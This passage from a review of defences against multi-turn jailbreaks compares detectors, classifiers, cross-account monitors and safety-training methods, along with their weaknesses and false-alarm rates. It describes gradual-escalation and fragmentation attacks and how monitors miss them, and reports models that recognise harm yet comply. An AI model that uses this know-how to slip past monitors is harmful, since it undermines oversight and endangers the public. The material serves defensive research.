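- **Accumulated information** measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight on sensitive facts. The score uses the square of the share disclosed. With three of six facts about a person, this factor is 0.25, and with all six it is 1.
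- **Softening refusals** is the downward slope of a line fitted to the model's recent refusals. If the first three of six replies refuse and the last three do not, the slope is −0.26 and the signal is 0.26.

The default score is a weighted sum of the three rescaled signals, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 respectively. Rescaled signals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.485, just above the default warning level of 0.45. The operator can see which signal contributed most. But the signals' reliability depends on how they are measured. Mishra and colleagues identify refusals by keywords, and in a check on 200 excerpts, the resulting labels agreed with those of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time.

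They also trained a small recurrent network on the three signals and five other measurements, including the length of each reply. The network can learn combinations that the weighted sum cannot express, such as drift that matters only when disclosures are also increasing.

### Accuracy on complete conversations

Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They compared it with general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. In the table, recall is the share of attacks a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

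| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

With recall *R* and precision *P*, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 score combines recall and precision, and is high only if both are high. Hu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.9394 for their detector and 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7, a lead of 0.07, but the two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. Opus's recall and precision give an F1 score of 0.84. The reported 0.8691 matches the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising attacks and one for recognising harmless conversations. If both detectors are scored on attacks alone, the lead is about 0.10.

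The comparison still gives the trained detector an advantage. Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations with the same kinds of attack as the test, while the Claude models had only a prompt. More than half of the test attacks were synthetic, and the training data included synthetic attacks built to similar patterns. The researchers removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. But their test provides little evidence of how the detector would handle a new kind of attack.

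Albrethsen and colleagues used a smaller test, with 210 multi-turn attacks from six sources and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext had a recall of 0.83, a precision of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.84. These figures imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The best existing classifiers in the comparison had an F1 score of 0.67. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 on the last five turns and 0.42 on the full conversation, which fits the earlier evidence on dilution.

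The F1 scores from the two tests are not comparable, partly because attacks made up 42% of one and 21% of the other. If attacks had made up 21% of Zscaler's test, its detector would have scored about 0.91 instead of 0.94, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Zscaler and Highflame both sell security products and assembled their own test sets, so independent tests would be more convincing.

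### Time to detection

A detector that recognises an attack only after the harmful reply has limited use. It can stop further help and alert the people who review accounts, but the user already has the answer. Hu and colleagues define the time of detection as the first turn at which the estimated probability of a jailbreak reaches the threshold:

*t̂* = min{*t* : *p*ₜ ≥ τ}

Suppose the probabilities over four turns are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector raises an alarm at turn 4. If the model gave the dangerous instructions at turn 3, the detector has classified the conversation correctly, but too late to prevent the harm.

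Hu and colleagues report only one verdict per conversation, not these times. In their data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content that the user obtained through manipulation. They remove the last reply before scoring, so if only that reply is harmful, a correct flag comes in time. If an earlier reply was already harmful, the detector may just be recognising that reply. The F1 score of 0.94 therefore does not show how many attacks the detector would have stopped. To stop them, it would also have to run after every message, which would give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

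Albrethsen and colleagues report that DeepContext took an average of 4.24 turns to detect an attack, in tests where the median attack lasted 7 turns. They do not report how often it detected an attack before the first harmful reply. Such averages can be misleading if they leave out missed attacks. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, had a lower average of 3.12 turns but caught only 36% of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it mostly caught the obvious ones, which are easy to detect early.

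Suppose two attacks last ten turns each. One detector catches the first attack at turn 2 and misses the second, while another catches both at turn 4. If the average detection turn includes only caught attacks, the first detector looks faster, at 2 against 4. If a missed attack counts as ten turns, the first detector's average rises to 6, while the second's stays at 4.

Detectors that raise the alarm earlier can also flag more harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues measured how many turns of an eight-turn attack remained when the alarm came, so a higher number means an earlier alarm. Their recurrent network left an average of 1.8 turns and flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations. A version trained not to rely on the type of attack left 3.7 turns but flagged 29% of harmless conversations. They had set both thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate set of conversations.

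### When counting turns is enough

A detector can score well on some datasets without recognising anything harmful. In one version of the CoSafe dataset, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 contrast cases have one. Because of this length confound, a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Many of the contrast cases are themselves direct attacks, so a low error rate on them would not show that a detector rarely flags harmless users.

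Mishra and colleagues' weighted score reached an AUC of 0.9999 on this dataset. When they compared the same attacks with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns, the AUC fell to 0.083, meaning that the ordinary chat scored higher than the attack in about 92% of pairs. People often change the subject in ordinary conversation, which raises the drift signal, while an attacker who escalates gradually may stay close to one topic.

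To remove the confound, Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and every attack has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They also trained their detector, a recurrent network, to discard information about length. A second network learns to predict the number of turns from the detector's internal state, while the detector learns to change that state so the prediction fails.

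On the first version of the benchmark, which had 1,200 conversations, the weighted score had an AUC of only 0.60, while the recurrent network reached 0.99. After the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword the template sentences used to build the conversations, the network's AUC fell to 0.83, so part of its success had come from recognising particular wording. The version trained to ignore the type of attack had an AUC of 0.92 on the reworded conversations.

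The recurrent network was worse at detecting types of attack it hadn't been trained on. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types and tested it on a fifth, the AUC averaged 0.63. It was 1.00 for attacks that gradually wear down refusals, but worse than chance for attacks that collect private facts (0.42) and those that split a forbidden request into pieces (0.34).

The network had a higher AUC in a test with human-written attacks, although it had trained only on synthetic conversations. It reached 0.92 on the 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 ordinary chats of equal length. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic data, it caught only 21% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the chats. Qwen3Guard, which received the whole transcript, had an AUC of 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 had 0.695. The attacks and the chats came from different collections, so differences in style may have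 helped any of the detectors.

Tracking the signals was not clearly faster either. In an eight-turn conversation, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds for each new message, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to process the full transcript. At 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds because the program recalculated them over the whole history.

Mishra and colleagues' recommended threshold, 0.492, also needs checking. They report that one version of the network caught every test attack at this threshold and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But they list a 90% detection rate for the same version at a lower threshold, 0.476. Raising a threshold cannot make a detector catch more attacks, so the two rates cannot both come from the same test data.

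The length confound may also affect the DeepContext results. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, and Albrethsen and colleagues do not report how well turn count alone would have separated the two. Hu and colleagues added 278 long harmless conversations to check whether their detector simply flags length.

### Judging a reply while the model writes it

Anthropic's exchange classifier first scores the user's prompt. As the model writes its reply, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the preceding conversation, and the system can stop the reply as soon as the score is too high. The classifier can reuse its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

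Cunningham and colleagues first built a classifier that used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, and then reduced its compute use in two steps. They put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, so that the main one processed only about 10% of traffic. In the final system, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. The table gives compute use relative to the older pair.

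| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities / test queries | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reported in an earlier paper that the older design added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the pair in the table has the same overhead, the final system adds less than 1%.

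The probe keeps a running average of its token scores, so it needs to store only one number between tokens. Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a complete exchange, while the probe must also score unfinished replies. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training gave every token equal weight, it would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

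Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to *e*ˢ, where *s* is the probe's averaged score there. A position with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. The probe then receives little penalty for giving the harmless paragraph a low score, but a large one for a confident false alarm on a harmless reply.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In the researchers' tests, the probe and the classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two classifiers were, so combining them caught more attacks than using either alone.

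Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier alone had two serious vulnerabilities, and the difference is too small to show that the final system is safer. Bounty testing can also miss attacks that other people find. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the target questions, for the version with two classifiers.

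Attackers may also get worse answers when they disguise their requests and the replies. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two such methods on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the methods is a concern because an attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy much less.

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, far below the 2.8% of harmless conversations that Zscaler's detector flagged in testing. Part of the gap comes from Zscaler's test data, in which Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Anthropic's system also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower subject. Cunningham and colleagues do not give separate results for gradual escalation, so it is unclear how well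 the system protects against it.

### Tasks split across conversations and accounts

Even a perfect conversation-level detector cannot connect requests in separate conversations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Some intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

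Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that this was hard to catch because an outside program split the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A provider can start by keeping a record for each account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that stores the most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. A window of recent messages would lose early evidence after enough harmless requests. The benefit of the stored record evidently depends on the model that scores the messages. The AUC for detecting harmful users rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a fine-tuned Llama Guard.

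An account record does not help if the attacker uses many accounts. Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that compares activity across users:

1. A standard monitor scores each request, together with its conversation, for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers and places it in a group with similar ones from other accounts.
3. If a group collects enough suspicious material, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model examines the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

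Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the new monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks, with false alarms on 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75%, with false alarms on 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both with false alarms on about 1.5%.

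The new monitor was better in both tests, but it caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. A real service would probably have a much lower share of attacks and could not tolerate so many false alarms. Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, counting a missed attack at its full length instead of averaging only over successful detections. The new monitor caught attacks up to about 30% earlier.

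Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's record too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across sessions and accounts. But Brown and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

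Monitoring of this kind has drawbacks for users who aren't attackers. The provider has to keep information after a conversation ends, and even a short record of the most suspicious messages may include someone's questions about drugs, illness or violence. If the provider also compares accounts, it could block a harmless request partly because strangers wrote something similar. Stronger identity checks can help when the provider cannot tell which accounts belong together, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that they reduce access and privacy.

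## Whether the model itself notices

A chat model processes the whole conversation before every reply, so in principle it could itself detect attacks. It would need three abilities: judging, when asked, whether a finished conversation was an attack; noticing an attack under way without being prompted to look for one; and acting on what it notices by refusing or giving a safer answer.

There is fairly good evidence that models can judge whether a conversation is a jailbreak when asked. Given only a prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the attacks in Zscaler's test. But the prompt told the model to look for jailbreaks and asked only for a verdict. During a real attack, the model is trying to answer the latest message, nobody has asked it to consider harm, and the most revealing messages may not have arrived yet. A good score on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a model will notice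 an attack while it is answering the attacker.

A model that gives a harmful reply may have recognised the harm and answered anyway, as Husieva and Alvarez inferred from models' activations.

### Harmful requests scattered through a long text

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models would refuse a harmful request that they had to piece together. The study used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The control text contained the full request, while the other texts contained two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the full request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to combine the information. The researchers tested the fragments alone and then scattered them through books, in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

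The table shows the share of safe replies for some of the models. The figures for fragments are averages over the three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Full request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments alone | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
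| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 56% | 43% | 42% |

On average, splitting the request mattered more than the length of the text. Splitting alone, without any filler, lowered the share of safe replies from 100% to 56%. Filling the context to 16,000 tokens lowered it by about another 13 points, and extending it to 64,000 made almost no further difference. Individual models varied, and Qwen3-Next did better with long texts than with the fragments alone.

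*LongSafety* (2025) suggests that a long text may distract a model from an unsafe instruction. Distraction alone would also make models miss requests stated in full, but most models still handled those safely at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, as the share it handled safely fell from 100% to 55%.

The safety scoring was lenient because a judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a reply with some prohibited content could pass. But the fragments often contained the technical facts, so a model that complied was partly assembling what the user had supplied. The test is therefore a better measure of whether models recognise harm than of how much they would help an attacker. It also used single prompts, and Fu and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to conversations.

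### Failing to notice, or noticing and answering anyway

A model might give fewer unsafe replies only because it can't put the fragments together, so the researchers also tested harmless requests split in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95% to 100% of these, but at 64,000 tokens it gave safe replies to only 2% of the harmful requests split into two or three fragments. The scores on harmless requests are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 examples per condition, but the gap is far too large for small samples to explain.

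Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in contexts of 16,000 tokens to see where the process failed. They varied how much the model reasoned before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Safe reply | Harm not recognised | Harm recognised, but model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

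If every safe reply came from recognising the harm, the model noticed it 27% of the time at low effort and 86% at high effort. Among the cases it noticed, the share of safe replies rose from 26% to 88%. More reasoning therefore seems to help the model both notice harm and respond safely once it has. The noticing rates are upper estimates, since some replies may have counted as safe only because they were incomplete. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

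The larger gpt-oss-120b also improved with more reasoning. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe replies rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With the fragments alone, the share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and barely changed at high. The extra reasoning takes compute. The smaller model wrote about 300 characters of reasoning at low effort and 3,900 at high.

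Longer reasoning may help partly because it gives the model time to use its safety training. In the published examples, gpt-oss-20b went straight to working out the answer at low effort, but at high effort it also recalled rules about disallowed content, applied them to the request and refused.

An instruction can have a similar effect. When the researchers added a system prompt asking models to consider the potential harm of the combined information, the share of safe replies rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. These models could evidently recognise much of the harm but often did so only when asked to consider it. With the prompt, GPT-5.2 also refused 13.3% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 2.3%, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt likewise helped the newer Claude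 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's conversations about self-harm.

### Training on multi-turn attacks

Developers can also try to train the model itself to respond correctly. The circuit breakers described earlier stopped few Crescendo attacks. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended them by adding harmful multi-turn examples to the training data.

They first tested the new data on Qwen2.5 7B. Circuit breakers trained only on single exchanges lowered Crescendo's success rate from 62% to 30%, and that of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, from 76% to 63%. Adding the multi-turn examples lowered the rates to 12% and 15.5%. But the model also refused 34% of harmless prompts on one test, up from 6.7%, and 43.7% on another, up from 14.7%.

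Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to an imprecise internal boundary. A question about the health effects of an illegal drug produces activations close to those for a harmful request, so training that disrupts one also disrupts the other. X-Boundary keeps the two training goals of circuit breakers. It adds harmless but sensitive examples to the texts whose activations should stay the same, and a third quantity to minimise:

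max(0, cos(*b*(*r*), *a*(*q*)))

Here *r* is a refusal of a harmful request and *q* is a harmless exchange on a sensitive subject. As before, *a* stands for the original model's activations and *b* for those of the model in training. Pushing the cosine to zero puts refusals at right angles to the harmless exchanges. Training also tends to move harmful texts toward the refusals, so it should separate the harmful texts from the harmless exchanges too.

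With these additions, refusals on the two tests fell to 5.3% and 15%, close to their levels before the multi-turn data was added. Attack success rates rose slightly, to 16% for Crescendo and 17.5% for ActorAttack. X-Boundary's main advantage over circuit breakers with the same attack data is fewer needless refusals, not stronger protection. The exceptions were two distilled reasoning models, which X-Boundary did protect better. On the one built from Llama 8B, ActorAttack succeeded 34% of the time with X-Boundary and 77.5% with circuit breakers.

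### Training models to assess the conversation

X-Boundary changes a model's internal states without requiring it to infer the user's intent. Two methods from 2026 train the model to infer that intent before every reply.

*TRACE* has the model list signs of manipulation, write a benign and an adversarial interpretation of the conversation, and score how plausible each is. The model then gives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or declines. To create training examples, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in this assessment at each turn of existing conversations. In effect, they trained a small model to detect manipulation unprompted, using judgments that a large model made when prompted.

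Training Llama 3.1 8B with data from five of seven multi-turn attacks reduced the average success rate of all seven from 74.9% to 14.5%. The success rates of the two attacks left out of the training data also fell sharply, from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3 8B.

In its assessments, the model reported a sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but almost never in ordinary conversations. By the seventh turn, it declined 76% of the time. The trained model fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, compared with 93.0% before training. However, those were single prompts, so they do not show how often the model would wrongly refuse someone in a long conversation about a difficult subject. The assessment adds about 250 tokens to each harmless turn and 520 to a turn in an attack.

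In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a shorter format in which the model assesses the user's intent, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. One version needs no judge because training rewards the model when its final decision matches a known label: "refuse" for conversations built from harmful requests and "comply" for ordinary chats. They compared their method with others, including X-Boundary, using the same training data for each.

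| Model and method | Safe replies, five test sets | Safe replies, MHJ | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| With X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| With the new format, untrained | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| With the new format, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| With X-Boundary | 64.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
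| With the new format, untrained | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| With the new format, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

X-Boundary worked much less well on Qwen3 than on Llama, and on both models it helped least against the human-written MHJ attacks. The new format protected better but caused more needless refusals. On a second set of harmless prompts, both trained models refused more than half. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues used general chats as harmless training data, while *TRACE* included harmless conversations on sensitive topics. The attacks were fixed scripts, so an attacker who adapted to the replies might succeed more often.

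One experiment bears on the difference between noticing harm and acting on it. When the researchers removed the written decision but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test set, and on the human-written attacks it fell below the level of the original model. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less, although the model refused more harmless requests. Writing down the user's intent was evidently not enough to make the model act on it. The experiment doesn't prove that the model noticed the harm and complied anyway, because an assessment that misread the intent would also have led to an unsafe reply.

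All these methods used fairly small open models. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies multi-turn safety training to models that process both images and text, and reports lower attack success at every conversation length it tested. But it too includes results from models with only 3 billion parameters. It is uncertain how much similar training would add to the safeguards of the largest commercial models.

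### Keeping the conversation in a safe region

A service can also detect these attacks outside the model. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) borrow a method from control engineering, where a controller keeps a machine within safe limits. A robot near the edge of a platform is still safe, but it may be moving too fast to stop in time. Similarly, a harmless reply can leave the conversation one question away from a harmful reply. The method aims to keep the conversation where no plausible next question would lead to one.

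The method represents the conversation after turn *k* as a list of numbers, *x*ₖ, which a small network updates with each user message *u*ₖ:

*x*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ)

Before the message reaches the language model, a second network predicts how a judge would grade the reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is harmful. The danger score is

*h* = P(grade 5) − the highest probability of any other grade.

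The filter blocks the message if *h* + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin. Suppose grade 5 has a probability of 0.35 and the most likely safe grade has 0.40. Then *h* is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, so the filter allows the message if η is 0 and blocks it if η is 0.1. Training also penalises early turns if the next message in a known attack would lead from them to danger.

The researchers prove that a conversation stays safe under certain conditions. The proof has to cover every question a user might plausibly ask, but in practice the researchers assume that messages from known attacks are the worst cases. The networks also only approximate how a real conversation develops. The method is therefore a trained filter without a general guarantee.

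With η at 0.001, Crescendo's success rate fell from 56.5% to 26% on GPT-4o and from 44.5% to 28% on o1, an early reasoning model. ActorAttack's success rate fell further, from 60% to 3.5% on GPT-4o and from 51% to 9% on o1. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by about two percentage points on both models.

That small rise understates the filter's side effects. On Llama 3 8B, the same margin lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 47%, because the filter blocked ordinary exam questions that had no conversation before them. With no margin, the score was 64.5%, but Crescendo still succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 45% without the filter.

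*TRACE* later tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B against seven attacks. The filter reduced the average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but it seems to recognise some styles of attack much better than others. With the filter, ActorAttack succeeded only 7.5% of the time, while X-Teaming still succeeded 85.8% of the time.

*One Turn Too Late*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, aims more specifically to find the earliest turn at which the model's proposed reply would give the user enough information to cause harm. Its method considers that reply, unlike Hu, Robey and Liu's filter, which acts before the model replies.

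### Whether better reasoning is enough

Some of this evidence supports the view that stronger reasoning will let models infer intent from a whole conversation. More reasoning alone raised gpt-oss-120b's share of safe replies from 12% to 63%, with no change to its weights. At 64,000 tokens, 78% of GPT-5.2's replies were safe, compared with 16% for the older GPT-4.1, though OpenAI also changed its safety training between the two.

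The opposing view is that safety training on short exchanges leaves a gap that ability alone does not close. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mathematics score on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but was among the least safe when the request was split into fragments. Across all 15, the correlation between mathematics score and safety at 64,000 tokens is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models but gives no sign that the more capable ones were safer. Gemini 3 Flash could piece together harmless requests almost perfectly, yet it complied with nearly all the harmful ones.

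The second view explains more of the current evidence, because models could often recognise harm but did so only after a prompt or further training. But the two views are partly compatible. Reasoning seems to help most when safety training has taught the model what to check for, and a more capable model may need less of that training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since Fu and colleagues ran their tests, so this comparison may be out of date.

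A fair test of the first view would compare models of increasing ability that had all received the same safety training. It would count heavily against this view if the stronger models were better at piecing together scattered information but no better at refusing the harmful requests they found, or if a model recognised harm and still complied at the same rate however long it reasoned. The results for gpt-oss-20b favour the first view, since cases where it recognised harm and still complied fell from 20.3% to 10.0%.

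The second view would be seriously weakened if a model trained for safety only on short exchanges refused scattered and gradually escalating harmful requests as reliably as openly harmful ones, without refusing harmless requests more often. The X-Boundary experiments found only partial transfer. Training on single exchanges halved Crescendo's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B but hardly affected ActorAttack's, while multi-turn examples greatly reduced both. Repeating that comparison on a much more capable model would show whether the benefit of multi-turn examples shrinks as general ability grows.
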